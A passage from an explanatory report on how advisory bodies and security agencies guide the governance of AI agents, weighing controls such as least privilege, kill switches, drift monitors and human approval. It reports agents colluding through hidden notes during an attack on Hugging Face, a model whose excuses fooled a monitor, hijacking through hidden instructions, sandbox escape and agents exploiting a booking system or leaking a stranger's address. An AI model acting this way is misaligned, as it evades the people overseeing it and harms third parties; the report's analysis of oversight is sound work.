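If the record shows that the first agent counted a £900 loan from Grace's sister as wages, the official can find the mistake in minutes, correct it and look for other applicants with the same problem. Without the source of each figure, the official might ask the model why it refused Grace, and the model would probably give a fluent answer that might have nothing to do with the loan.

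A complete record can also show that a decision has no good explanation. If the council reruns Grace's application 20 times with identical documents and the agents refuse it 12 times and grant it eight, her refusal was partly due to chance. To avoid this, the council could let agents gather the facts and their sources, and have a conventional program or an official apply the rules. The council could then state and repeat its reasons for a refusal.

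Having an official approve each refusal helps only if the official considers the case. If the log shows that the official approved 100 refusals in 50 minutes, Grace has good reason to doubt that anyone looked at her bank statements.

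## What advisory reports recommend once they have named the risks

The council that refused Grace a grant needs to know what its agents must record and which decisions an official must make. It might look in an advisory report, written by people who study AI for governments but cannot issue rules. Several such reports now warn about agents, but few contain instructions the council could follow.

### US advice from before agents were common

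The National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC), whose members come from companies, universities and civil society, advises the US president on AI. NAIAC's *Findings* (2023) summarises what experts told the committee about future AI risks at a public hearing that August. It warns that AI systems might get around their safety measures or take actions that their developers do not fully understand, but it does not discuss AI agents specifically. The committee also reported the experts' suggestion to require "kill switches" for rogue AIs, but did not specify who should build them, which systems needed them or how to test them.

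The committee returned to AI safety in *Findings & Recommendations* (NAIAC, May 2024), which does not cover agents either. It argued that safety depends on how organisations use a system as well as on the model, and cited a finding that 86% of generative AI evaluations covered only what a system could do, not how people interact with it or how it affects society. The committee recommended that the US AI Safety Institute, then a new part of NIST, develop "rigorous evaluation standards" for technical faults, social effects, and near-term and long-term risks. An auditor could check whether the institute had published any standards, but not whether they were rigorous enough.

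The omission of agents is understandable, since their use grew sharply only in 2025. The committee also had little research to draw on, and noted that only about 2% of AI studies dealt with safety.

### Irish advice that treats agents as a coming risk

Ireland's AI Advisory Council, an independent body that the government set up, published its recommendations in February 2025. Irish Legal News' *Ireland's AI Advisory Council publishes landmark recommendations* lists their six subjects, which include skills, education, infrastructure and biometrics but not agents. The council called on the government to invest in a public "AI Observatory" with real-time data on areas such as jobs, investment and public attitudes. Anyone could check whether the government had built it, but none of the council's examples of data would show how often agents leak information or exceed their permissions.

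A second Irish body, the National Economic and Social Council (NESC), included a short section on agents in *Artificial Intelligence in Service of Society* (April 2026). The report covers AI broadly and was not intended to examine any one issue in depth. NESC notes that agents still fail often and depend on human oversight, and that greater autonomy would make oversight and accountability harder. It cites research in which one compromised agent spread harmful behaviour through a whole group of agents.

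NESC's advice on safe and ethical AI is to convert "high-level principles into concrete operational tools". The aim is sensible, but the advice is itself a high-level principle because it doesn't specify who should write the tools or what the tools should require of an organisation that runs an agent. NESC also recommends "anticipatory governance", the use of foresight, scenario planning and continuous monitoring in policy-making. This could help a government notice new risks from agents, but it doesn't include any steps for Grace's council to take this year.

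### Reports that gather evidence

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) makes no specific policy recommendations. World leaders at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park asked for a shared evidence base on advanced AI, and this is the second report in the resulting series. More than 100 experts contributed. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of a panel that gave technical feedback, but the writing team kept full control of the content.

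Bengio and colleagues attribute several risks to agents, including fewer chances for people to step in, errors that spread from one agent to another, shared failures among agents built on the same model, and hijacking through hidden instructions. Their privacy example is an agent that exposed a user's private image by sending it to an outside tool. The 2026 edition of their report does not cover general privacy problems because it concentrates on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities.

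The report describes possible remedies without telling anyone to adopt them. For example, organisations "could pilot AI systems in limited sandboxed environments" before using them more widely. This suggestion specifies who could act and how, but it is optional and sets no failure rate above which an organisation should decide against wider use. The summer's incidents also showed that a sandbox needs controls of its own. Bengio and colleagues conclude that no combination of current methods makes AI reliable enough for critical uses. They leave policymakers with several open problems, such as how to ensure users have accurate information about an agent's performance and who should be liable when several agents contribute to a failure.

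The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that advises its mostly wealthy members on public policy, has set up a Working Group on Agentic AI in Government. The group's members, who come from governments in different parts of the world, explained their purpose in September in *Governing with agentic AI* (2026), which gives their own views and not necessarily the OECD's. They believe that agents could improve public services, but that capabilities are developing faster than the arrangements needed to keep agents safe, secure and trustworthy. The group's goal is to understand "what governing with agentic AI should look like in practice", which is a research question and not a recommendation that a department can comply with.

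The group's definition of "agentic AI systems" could also cause problems later. It follows an OECD paper in using the term to mean, generally, several coordinated agents that pursue complex objectives over long periods. That would include the three agents that handle Grace's application, but it might not include a single agent with access to every applicant's bank statements, which could leak them just as easily. Any advice the group gives should state whether it covers single agents.

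### India's committee and its general safeguards

In July 2025, India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) set up a committee to review existing laws, study developments abroad and draft guidelines for governing AI. The resulting *India AI Governance Guidelines*, released that November, deal mostly with AI in general, from subsidised computer chips to deepfakes, but one passage concerns "AI agents". The committee thought that agents' ability to direct their own actions and work together might require a new approach to governance. It warned that advanced systems might create "covert protocols" for communicating, or cooperate in ways that worsen security problems, spread disinformation and lead to loss of control. It also asked whether privacy rules that limit the purposes of data collection are compatible with modern AI, but did not connect this question to agents.

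To address the risks from agents, the committee called for monitoring standards, audit trails and "human-in-the-loop mechanisms" at "critical decision points". It explained elsewhere that a person should be able to review, override or supplement an AI system's output before it causes harm. The recommended action is fairly clear, but the committee did not say who should take it or what counts as a critical decision point. Grace's council could decide that only the final letter is critical, and an agent could then count her sister's loan as wages without anyone checking.

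The committee recognised that people cannot supervise everything, such as high-speed trading, where it said organisations should consider automatic circuit breakers. Circuit breakers also suit an agent that can erase a database in seconds. But an organisation can follow this advice without adopting one, because it only has to consider it.

The committee's proposal for a national database of AI incidents is much more specific. The database would draw on local ones, run in a common format by regulators or other authorised bodies, and organisations could report their own incidents confidentially and without threat of penalty. An inspector could check most of these provisions. However, the committee cites the OECD's definition of an AI incident, which requires the AI to have led, directly or indirectly, to a specific harm. An agent that escaped its sandbox but caused no such harm would not count,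 whereas NIST, the NSA and CISA ask organisations to prepare for near-misses too.

Four months later, committee member Amlan Mohanty gave agents much more attention in *Governing AI Agents* (Mohanty, 2026). He examines "cascading risks", in which one failure sets off others, and lists human oversight, access controls, liability and cross-border disputes among the unresolved issues. The committee had already recommended human oversight, so his list suggests that the committee's general wording had not settled how to provide it.

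### The Singapore report and its duties for each organisation

The most detailed advice came from a meeting that Singapore hosted in May 2026. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of AI companies, universities and government safety institutes. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) sets out the research that the group considers most urgent. Casper and Mindermann describe it as "not a policy document", but a companion report offers practical guidance on managing the risks of agents.

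The companion report matches ten hazards with ten principles. The security hazards include attackers who tamper with an agent's tools and agents that exploit one another, and the safety hazards include agents that drift outside their limits and agents that nobody can stop. None of the ten hazards is specifically about personal data, though the report's discussion of least privilege covers the theft of sensitive data. An agent that had permission to read Sofia's email and then remembered her illness would therefore fit poorly into the list.

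For each principle, the paper divides the work between the companies involved, which makes its advice easier to test than India's. The table applies the test for concrete controls to five of the paper's measures. A deployer is an organisation that puts an agent to use.

| Measure | Who must act | Is it clear when it applies? | Possible check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set "explicit reauthorisation gates" | Deployer | Yes, whenever an action is outside the task's scope | Request such an action and see whether the agent stops |
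| Prevent "excessive host-level access" | Deployer | No, because "excessive" has no definition | None until someone sets a limit |
| Provide isolated environments with restricted access to files and networks | Cloud platform | Yes, when a deployer relies on the platform for isolation | Try to open a forbidden file or address from inside |
| Alert users to consequential decisions as they occur | Deployer | Partly, since the deployer sets the threshold | Compare the agent's log with the alerts |
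| Use "demonstrated agent performance data" to decide when to relax approval | Agent developer | No, because the authors give no amount or kind of data | Ask to see the data, with no standard to judge it by |

The paper also makes "whoever controls the product surface" responsible for isolating an agent from the rest of a computer system. The other advisers don't say who is responsible. If Grace's council buys a finished product, the product's developer must isolate the agent. If the council assembles its own agent from free software, the council and its cloud provider must isolate it. A council official could use this rule when writing a contract.

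The reports' advice on relaxing approval needs more work. They propose giving agents more autonomy once they have performed reliably, but the value of this test depends on how long the trial lasts. If the council stops reviewing an agent's decision letters after 100 letters without a serious error, an agent with a 1% serious error rate would pass the trial 37% of the time, since 0.99^100 is about 0.37. It would pass a trial of 300 letters only 5% of the time. To rule out an error rate of 0.1% with the same confidence, the council would need to review about 3,000 letters. Even then, the trial may not have included any attacks on the agent.

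Casper and Mindermann call the companion report's findings exploratory, with good reason. The principles came partly from what leading AI companies already do, and staff from several of those companies contributed to the report. When companies independently adopt the same control, that is some evidence that it is practical, but weaker evidence that it is sufficient, because the companies may all have left out something expensive.

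The companion report covers agents that are compromised, misused or malfunctioning, so it also excludes agents that work as their developers built them but effectively pursue the wrong goals. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had not been hijacked, and people could reasonably disagree about whether they were malfunctioning or doing what their training had rewarded.

### The case for stopping at the risks

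Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive evidence. Advisers who name the risks without making recommendations can defend that choice in four main ways.

Some advisory reports have no mandate to go beyond naming the risks. The *International AI Safety Report* is useful to governments with very different laws because they can accept its account of the evidence without accepting a policy. If it had recommended a licensing system for agents, a government that opposed licensing would have had a reason to dispute the evidence too. This is a good defence of the report's decision not to recommend policy, but it does not apply to India's committee, because the ministry had asked it for guidelines.

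The technology also changes quickly. In February, Bengio and colleagues wrote that empirical evidence of collusion between agents was limited. By July, OpenAI's agents were using a shared message board during their attack on Hugging Face. Controls designed around the February evidence might not have addressed collusion at all.

A third defence is that existing law already covers much of the harm. India's committee concluded that the country did not need a separate AI law for now, because its laws on data protection, consumer protection and crime also apply when someone uses AI. Courts and regulators can enforce such laws immediately.

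Finally, a detailed recommendation may preserve a bad practice. Anthropic's experiment with coding testers showed that having a person approve each action is a weak control. If an adviser had recommended it to every operator, those who built their systems and staffing around it might have been slow to switch.

### The case for prescribing controls

Organisations are deploying agents before advisers have finished their work. Casper and Mindermann report that releases of agents accelerated sharply in 2025, and that OpenClaw and software derived from it became the fastest-growing open-source projects in history. They also say that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. If so, more research will not be enough, and the people running agents also need instructions for using those methods and a reason to use them.

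The message board at OpenAI shows that a warning is of limited use without a specific control. India's committee had written about covert communication between AI systems eight months before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents did something similar when they left notes for each other in a software store. But the committee had asked for "clear monitoring standards", from which an engineer would not have known to check the store or close it. NIST, the NSA and CISA did not advise organisations to restrict agents to intended communication channels until October, after the damage was done. Giving that advice earlier would have had little downside, even if the risk had never materialised.

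Existing law does not fill this gap, because it can settle who pays for a harm but rarely specifies which tool calls an operator should log. India's committee also found the law unclear. It wanted Parliament to amend the Information Technology Act of 2000 so that developers, deployers and users of AI would know their obligations. The Act protects intermediaries, such as telecoms companies, from liability for other people's content if they do not alter it or choose who receives it. The committee doubted that this protection extends to many AI systems that generate or modify content. An agent that writes an email and picks the recipients seems even less likely to qualify.

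Small organisations would gain the most from precise advice. A bank can pay engineers to work out which settings an "audit trail" requires, but a travel agency with ten staff probably can't. India's committee acknowledged that public officials and regulators often lack the technical knowledge to evaluate AI purchases or manage the risks. It suggested toolkits and playbooks to help firms comply with voluntary measures. An expert committee is better placed than a travel agency to decide what goes into a playbook.

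Advisory reports can still preserve bad practice, but the risk depends on what they prescribe. Advisers can prescribe a result and a test, set a date for review, and leave the method to the engineers. For example, they could require an operator to be able to stop an agent and all its sub-agents within ten minutes, and to prove it in a drill twice a year. That requirement would still make sense after the operator changed models, whereas a requirement to use a particular filter may be out of date within months. Since nobody has to follow an advisory report, its mistakes are easier to correct than those in a statute. But Wallsten and Oh Lam warn that voluntary standards tend to become compulsory in practice, which is a reason to write the tests carefully.

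This seems to me a stronger position than silence about controls, at least for bodies that governments have asked for guidance.

### What happened to the recommendations

India offers the clearest record because two groups advised the same ministry within a year. According to Storyboard18's *MeitY releases AI governance guidelines report*, the first group's recommendations in January 2025 included a technical secretariat, an AI incident database and voluntary commitments from industry. In November, the second group, the drafting committee, again recommended an incident database and voluntary measures, and proposed that a committee of technology and policy experts advise a new governance group. The database was still only a proposal ten months after it was first recommended, and the committee's action plan scheduled a working incident system for the medium term.

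General principles were adopted faster, probably because a principle such as "People First" doesn't require anyone to build a database or pay staff to run it. A committee of the Reserve Bank of India published seven principles for AI in finance in August 2025. The drafting committee adapted them for every sector by November, and in February 2026 the Press Information Bureau, the Indian government's press office, presented them as the basis of the country's "AI Governance Philosophy".

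The Indian government has also chosen to keep the guidelines general. In December 2025 the Press Information Bureau (2025) called them "principle-based and not prescriptive" and said they were meant to support responsible use without stifling innovation. Enforcement stays with each sector's regulators. The committee expected that some voluntary measures might become mandatory as the industry matures, so a financial or health regulator could still replace the phrase "critical decision points" with a list of specific decisions.

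In the United States, NAIAC's request for broad evaluation standards has been only partly met. CAISI (called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025) has done detailed work on agents, but its published tests of them concentrate on hijacking, which is much narrower than the mix of technical and social questions that NAIAC wanted. The "kill switch" has gained more support. In their October practices, NIST, the NSA and CISA say that organisations should be able to stop agents rapidly. The Singapore companion report suggests switches that the agent cannot tamper with, for stopping a single task, a session or the whole system. There is no sign that NAIAC's 2023 findings led to either recommendation, and the summer's incidents are a more plausible cause of the October practices.

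The *International AI Safety Report* has mainly influenced other advice. Casper and Mindermann use it as a source on how errors spread between agents. Antonio Krüger, who heads the German research centre DFKI and served on the report's expert panel, responded by calling for a national AI safety institute to advise the federal government, according to DFKI's *2026 International AI Safety Report published*. Such an institute might eventually write controls, but the proposal adds another step before the evidence reaches operators.

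Of the recommended controls, least privilege is the most established in official guidance. The companion report cites guidance from Singapore, where the authorities tell developers to limit each agent's tools, and from China, where a ministry recommends against giving agents administrator rights. This guidance predates the companion report, so the report can't have influenced it. The companion report also takes part of its list of hazards from security guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners published in May. Here, engineers and security agencies supplied the detail, and the advisers collected it and sorted it by who should act.

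That sorting helps organisations that would never read a dozen separate documents, but it does not make the controls compulsory. Casper and Mindermann acknowledge that least privilege is not yet an enforceable regulation for agents. Insurers could apply some pressure by charging more for agents with broad permissions, but according to the companion report, methods for pricing agents' failures are still at an early stage.

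## Security and governance guidance that sets out controls

In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies recommended more than 100 measures, including least privilege. Singapore published a framework for agents in January and revised it in May, and the Government of Canada has a guide for its federal departments. All three documents explain how to set up and run an agent, which few advisory reports do. Grace's council could take many of its instructions from them, but would have to decide which measures to adopt first and how strictly to apply them.

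### Five kinds of risk and four stages of work

The six agencies sort the risks of agents into five categories.

| Category | What goes wrong | Example from the guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than it needs, or an attacker steals its identity | An attacker takes over a minor tool and gains a procurement agent's power to approve payments |
| Design and configuration | Developers or operators set the system up insecurely | An outdated list of permitted commands lets an agent do more than anyone intended |
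| Behaviour | An agent acts in ways nobody expected | An agent told to maximise a system's uptime turns off security updates because they require restarts |
| Structural | Connections between agents, tools and outside services spread or multiply faults | An attacker sends inputs that make an agent use up its computing power |
| Accountability | Nobody can establish what caused an action | Several agents each contribute to a wrong payment |

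The categories overlap, which could mislead an organisation that assigns each one to a different team. The agencies class the agent that deleted the firewall logs as a behaviour risk, but it did what an employee asked, and it could do so only because it had permission to write to any file. Narrower permissions, which belong to the first category, would have prevented the deletion. Personal data has no category of its own. The agencies warn that agents gather prompts, company records and keys in one place, which attracts thieves, but they don't discuss an agent that reads too much about someone like Sofia and stores it.

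The measures cover an agent's life from design to daily use, and the agencies name the main audience for each stage. At the design stage, developers should give each agent its own cryptographic identity, limit the routes its plans may take, and build in points where a person can interrupt or reverse its work. During development, developers and vendors should train agents in simulated environments, where mistakes do no harm, and test them under changing conditions, such as with and without web access or other agents.

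Vendors and operators should deploy an agent in phases. They should write down what it must never do, set it to stop and ask a person when it is uncertain, and test their plan for responding to a compromised agent. Once the agent is in use, they should monitor its internal steps as well as its outputs, issue credentials for high-impact actions only when the agent needs them, and keep testing whether it can bypass its safeguards.

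An operator often can't carry out the later measures unless the developer has done the earlier ones. Suppose an update makes the council's agent refuse valid grant applications, and the council wants to restore last week's version. The agencies list the ability to restore an earlier version among the development measures. If the developer left it out, the council can only switch the agent off. The agencies suggest that buyers consult the design and development sections when choosing a product, which is probably the best use a small organisation could make of those sections.

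### Low-risk tasks and critical infrastructure

The agencies say that organisations should use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks", but on the same page they say that agents "increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and defence sectors" and support mission-critical work. They make the advice less clear in the conclusion, where they tell organisations to deploy agents gradually, "beginning with" low-risk tasks, which implies that riskier ones may follow. Several of the measures also make sense only for riskier work. For example, the agencies want both a person and several agents to agree before any high-stakes action, but an organisation that used agents only for low-risk tasks would have no such actions to approve.

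The two statements are compatible if the first is advice and the second describes what organisations already do. A security team at a water company may have had no say in the decision to use agents but still needs to know how to protect them. An agent in a critical sector may also do low-risk work, such as filing maintenance reports. The extra measures then guard against the company misjudging a task's risk or the agent acting outside its task. The agencies ask designers to ensure that an agent approved for low-risk tasks can't move into riskier ones by itself.

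Even on this reading, the agencies don't say whether the water company should remove, restrict or more closely watch an agent that already adjusts its pumps, and they set no deadline. They also don't define "low-risk". The company could argue that adjusting the pumps is low-risk because an engineer can restore the old schedule at any time, but that would not undo a flood. A more useful rule would limit agents to reading from systems that people's safety depends on until the operator has shown in a drill that it can stop the agent and run the system without it.

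The agencies did not resolve the conflict after the summer's incidents. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's edition of the same guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), was last modified on 10 September and still contains both statements. The UK's cyber security centre published further advice in August, and Australia published guidance on harnesses in September.

### Singapore's four dimensions

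Singapore's main guidance is the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency. It is for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. In *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the country's digital ministry (MDDI) described it as the world's first comprehensive guide of its kind. More than 60 companies commented on the January version before IMDA revised it on 20 May.

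IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space (the range of things it can do) from its autonomy (how much it decides for itself). A coding agent that is free to search and read any file to diagnose a fault, but can't change anything, has a lot of autonomy and a small action-space. Another agent can edit files and browse the web but needs approval at each step, so it has a large action-space and little autonomy. The distinction is useful because an operator can adjust one without the other. If reviewers can't keep up with the second agent's approval requests, the operator can take away some of its tools instead of letting it act unsupervised.

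IMDA's framework has four dimensions. In the first, an organisation assesses the risks and limits them before it deploys an agent. IMDA lists factors that make an error more harmful, including access to sensitive data, actions that are hard to reverse and the power to change records. Other factors make an error more likely, including complex tasks, freedom to plan, interaction between several agents and reliance on an outside supplier's agent. Access to external systems appears on both lists, because an agent can leak data to those systems and attackers can use them to reach the agent. IMDA adds that a fixed procedure suits some jobs better than an agent does.

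The limits that follow include restricting the agent's tools and having it follow a written procedure. As a rule of thumb, IMDA says that users should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. The six agencies left open whose rights a system should check, and this rule partly answers that question. Under it, Maria could not authorise the procurement agent to approve payments, because she can't approve them herself. But an agent may also have rights that come with its role, and the rule does not limit those.

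The second dimension makes people accountable. Leaders decide what agents may be used for, product teams build and test them, security teams set basic protections and test them by attacking them, and users follow the rules and report faults. IMDA wants a person to approve actions that are high-stakes, irreversible or unusual, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. The AEPD's guidance, published a month later, has the same example and a similar set of four autonomy levels. Official documents that recommend the same control may therefore have borrowed it from each other or from a common source, so their agreement is weak evidence that the control works.

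The third dimension covers technical controls and testing. Testers should check whether the agent completes its task, follows procedures, copes with errors, and calls the right tools in the right order with the right inputs. They should repeat the tests many times, because an agent that behaves well once may not do so again. After deployment, the operator should respond to each alert according to its seriousness, which may mean leaving a minor alert for a scheduled review or halting the agent until someone has looked at a serious one.

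Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the May revision also explains how to choose between controls built into the system's structure or rules and those that rely on a model or its instructions. In its advice on OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, IMDA tells organisations to enforce human approval in the surrounding system where possible, because an agent may bypass or "forget" an instruction in its prompt. The safety researcher whose agent deleted her email had relied on such an instruction.

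The fourth dimension concerns users. An organisation should tell customers when they are dealing with an agent, what it can decide, how it uses their data and whom to contact if it malfunctions. Employees who work with agents should also learn how agents commonly fail. IMDA worries that employees will lose basic skills if agents do all the entry-level work that used to train them. Baker McKenzie notes that the revision also treats this loss of skills as a threat to business continuity, since staff may be unable to take over when an agent breaks down.

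### What four organisations did with the framework

The May revision includes case studies from organisations that use agents. The most detailed one available is about Dayos, a software company that replaced its system for handling internal IT requests with an agent. Dayos scored each type of request by how much harm an error would do, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. It then divided the requests into three tiers.

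| Tier | Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Password resets, access requests | Resolve the request once the user confirms the proposed fix |
| 2 | 30% | Failed connections between systems | Diagnose the fault and propose a fix for an engineer to approve |
| 3 | 10% | Security changes, new software releases | Nothing |

This is a more usable version of the six agencies' low-risk rule because it gives staff three questions for deciding what counts as low-risk. The answers can still be wrong. Dayos treats password resets and access requests as fully reversible, and no engineer checks them beforehand. But an impostor who gets an employee's password reset can read that employee's files, and changing the password again doesn't undo that. The only confirmation comes from the person who made the request, who may be the impostor. A reviewer later audits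 a sample of these cases "biweekly", which could mean twice a week or every two weeks.

Dayos reports that the change took 45 days and saves $121,000 a year in licence fees. It doesn't report how often the agent made mistakes or how many the audits found, so the case study shows that a company can run such a system but not that the tiers make it safe.

Rajah & Tann's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies* describes three others. GovTech, which builds digital services for Singapore's government, introduced coding agents in phases. At first only its own employees could use them, on low-risk systems and without external tools. In the meantime, GovTech set up central logging, tested the agents against attacks and made approval requests less tiring to review. This is a good example of what the six agencies mean by progressive deployment, because each restriction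 gave GovTech time to build the control that would replace it.

Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, asks for approval by default before it edits files, runs commands or uses the network, and it explains complicated commands in plain English. If a command looks suspicious, the agent asks again even if the user has already approved that kind of command, which protects people who clicked "always allow" and forgot. Workday, which sells personnel and finance software, tells its employees when they are dealing with an agent and shows them the agent's reasoning, which may help them spot an error but can also be misleading.

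### Canada's guide for federal departments

The Government of Canada adds two principles for agents to its existing ones for generative AI. The first, bounded autonomy, means setting tight limits beforehand on an agent's data, tools and actions. The second, recoverability, means that people can pause or stop the agent and quickly return the system to a safe state. The government says departments should consider an agent only if they have defined its intended outcomes, the limits on its decisions and who is accountable, and can manage its risks for as long as they use it.

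The guidance recommends that an agent start with read-only access and gain the power to edit or send only for the step that requires it. Its screen should show a label such as "draft only" and a short list of what it can and can't do. The department should have a switch outside the agent that can disable it. Human experts should occasionally do the agent's tasks by hand and compare the results, which could show that the agent has got worse or that the staff have lost practice.

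The guide also sensibly advises departments to limit what they log. For each tool call, they should record the tool's name, the time, the outcome and the type of information the agent sent. They should keep the information itself only when oversight, security or the programme's integrity requires it. If Daniel's employer had followed this advice, the log would show that the assistant had searched his mailbox without necessarily containing Sofia's diagnosis. An investigator might later need the omitted text, so departments still have to decide which cases justify keeping it.

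Canada's two case studies are illustrative, unlike Singapore's. In one, an agent drafts replies to the public but cannot send them or change the status of a request. When demand surges, it causes the system to close requests after it drafts replies. The safeguards detect this, and employees reopen the cases. The guide presents this as a success, but an agent that could not change a request's status should not have been able to close one. The guide says the software closes a request automatically after certain other actions, so the department had probably removed the agent's permission to close requests but left it able to take another action with the same effect. A tester would find this by trying every permitted action and checking what changed, but not by reading the list of permissions.

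Canadian departments also receive conflicting advice about riskier work. The six agencies, including Canada's cyber security centre, tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks. The guide tells departments to explore low-risk internal work "before higher-impact use cases". It warns of extra dangers when agents help with grants or procurement but doesn't rule out these uses. A department that wants an agent to assess grant applications could meet the guide's conditions and still go against the centre's advice.

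### Five measures, from precise to unproven

The table lists five measures from the three documents, what each would require an organisation to do, and what the organisation could then prove.

| Measure | What the organisation must do | What it could prove |
|---|---|---|
| Require mutual transport layer security (six agencies) | Give each agent and service a digital certificate and refuse connections without a valid one | That a test connection without a certificate fails |
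| Deal with agents whose owner leaves (Canada) | Pause, reassign or switch off the agents unless someone else explicitly takes them over | That no running agent belongs to a former employee |
| Monitor reviewers' override rates and response times (Singapore) | Record how often and how quickly people reject an agent's proposals | What the figures are, but not whether they are good enough |
| Monitor for goal drift (six agencies) | Compare an agent's current objective with an approved one before it acts | That a comparison took place |
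| Have agents check each other's outputs (six agencies) | Run a second agent alongside the first | That the second agent ran |

Mutual transport layer security extends the method that protects most websites. Normally only the website proves its identity, to the browser. In the mutual version both sides do, so the procurement agent and the finance system would each present a certificate. This control is unusually clear because the agencies address it to developers and apply it to every call between agents, or between an agent and a service. But they overstate it when they say that it ensures non-repudiation, meaning that nobody can later deny having sent a message. The method proves who was at each end of a connection, but it doesn't leave a signed copy of each message. For that, an organisation would need to sign commands cryptographically, which is another of the agencies' measures. Like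 other proofs of identity, neither measure stops a hijacked agent.

The Canadian rule on departing employees is less technical and just as easy to check. It applies to both personal and official agents when their owner leaves a role, a department or the government. An auditor could search the register of agents for the names of everyone who left in the past three months. This would find a forgotten agent that still has access to a mailbox, but it would miss one that the employee built privately and never registered. The department should therefore also look for credentials that are still in use after their owner has left.

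Singapore's measure is easy to carry out but hard to interpret. If one in 200 of an agent's proposals is wrong, a perfect reviewer would reject one proposal in 200, but so would a careless reviewer who rejected proposals at random at that rate. An auditor can learn more from response times, since nobody can check a ten-page contract in four seconds. Planted errors, described earlier, would make both figures more informative, and an organisation could set a minimum number for reviewers to catch and investigate when they catch fewer.

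To detect goal drift, the agencies recommend comparing an agent's active objective with the approved version "before execution", but the active objective is hard to determine. The harness stores the original instruction, but that text stays the same even if the agent's conduct changes, so comparing it with the approved version would not reveal drift. The model may write out its current plan, but it may not follow that plan. The operator could instead use a second model to infer the objective from the agent's actions, which would require a difficult judgment. For example, if an agent that is supposed to keep an office supplied with paper starts comparing printer leases, it may have drifted, or it may have found a cheaper way to do its job.

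Even a fairly good detector could produce mostly false alarms. Suppose an agent drifts in one of every 1,000 tasks, and the detector catches 90% of the real cases but also flags 5% of the normal ones. Over 1,000 tasks it would raise about 51 alarms, and on average only 0.9 of them would be real. With fewer than one real alarm in 50, staff would soon stop investigating them. The detector may also classify the agent's excuses as valid, as Anthropic's monitoring software did with those of Mythos 5. An operator needs to test the comparison on known cases of drift to prove that it works, because a record that it ran isn't enough.

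Having agents check each other has a similar weakness. If two agents each miss 10% of errors, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 1%. If the second agent misses half of the errors that the first one misses, perhaps because the two run on similar models, both will miss 5%, which is five times as many but still fewer than one agent would miss alone. Testing the agents with planted errors would measure the true figure here too. The agencies recommend regular tests of whether agents can get round safeguards in general, but they don't ask for this specific test.

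The agencies say that current methods of evaluating agents can overlook critical faults and that the gaps make reliable validation "nearly impossible". They want researchers to develop better tests. The guidance would have been more helpful to operators if the agencies had marked which measures depend on that research, since they list a certificate check and a drift detector in the same way and with the same confidence.

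### Thresholds, priorities, costs and evidence

The three documents seldom specify how much control is enough. The six agencies require approval for "high impact" actions without defining high impact, and IMDA tells each organisation to decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable. This restraint is reasonable because a £500 mistake matters more to a travel agency with ten staff than to a bank. But the documents could still have told each organisation to write down its own limit before deployment and record every breach, so that an auditor could check the organisation against that limit.

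The lack of priorities is a bigger problem for small organisations. The agencies stress least privilege throughout, and an appendix lists general security practices to have in place before introducing an agent. But they don't rank the measures for agents, so a travel company could spend a spare week on trust scores and leave its agent with access to every customer's passport.

The evidence from earlier sections suggests a rough order for introducing controls. The agency should first give the agent its own account with only the access it needs, cap its payments, and keep backups and logs that the agent can't alter. It should then make sure it can stop the agent and withdraw its credentials. These measures limit the damage whether the cause is a hidden instruction, a misread request or a model prone to risky actions. Next, the agency could require approval for the few irreversible actions.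 Anomaly detectors and extra agents can wait until someone has time to test them.

The documents offer little guidance on costs. Having three agents agree on an action could roughly triple the cost of running the model for that step, and organisations must also pay people to review alerts. The Canadian guide comes closest to covering this. It tells departments to plan how much oversight an agent will need, how they will resource it and how they will deal with reviewers' fatigue. The six agencies instead ask organisations to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. They also sensibly suggest simplifying or eliminating low-value processes before automating them with an agent, which may save more money than the agent would.

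Evidence that the measures work is also scarce in the guidance. The six agencies explain risks through invented scenarios and don't estimate how much any measure would reduce those risks. Singapore's examples are real, but IMDA asked for case studies that "demonstrate good practices", which doesn't encourage companies to submit failures. Readers could learn at least as much from a company that tried phased deployment and still lost data as from GovTech's success. Until organisations publish such failures, the best evidence for many of these controls comes from experiments such as those on prompt injection and approval fatigue, which tested specific designs rather than whole programmes of guidance.

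### People the guidance hardly reaches

The six agencies' guidance is for governments, critical infrastructure and industry, and Canada's is for its own departments. Singapore's guidance goes further and covers organisations' responsibilities to users. IMDA's advice on OpenClaw also warns against installing it on a personal device that holds sensitive data, which applies equally to home users and employees. However, agents can also harm people who do not use them.

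*Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026) reports two such cases. An agent trying to book a gym class in Australia found a weakness in the booking system and removed another person from the waiting list. In Canada, Meta's Muse agent gave a buyer the home address of someone selling goods on Facebook Marketplace and arranged for the buyer to visit without the seller's knowledge.

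Existing advice might have prevented the second case. IMDA counts sending communications as an irreversible action that should need approval, and a reviewer would probably have asked whether the seller had agreed. The gym case is harder to prevent, because the agent's operator may not have known about the weakness and the gym had no control over the agent. A clear instruction to use the website only as an ordinary customer could have helped, and so could better security at the gym. The person who lost a place had no contract with the agent's operator and probably no way to find out what had happened.

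The six agencies tell operators to detect, contain and recover from incidents, and to share intelligence with trusted partners, but they don't tell operators to inform strangers whom the agent has harmed. The US practices published in October do include coordinating with affected parties, so using both documents would give an operator a more complete plan.

### Signs that organisations are using the guidance

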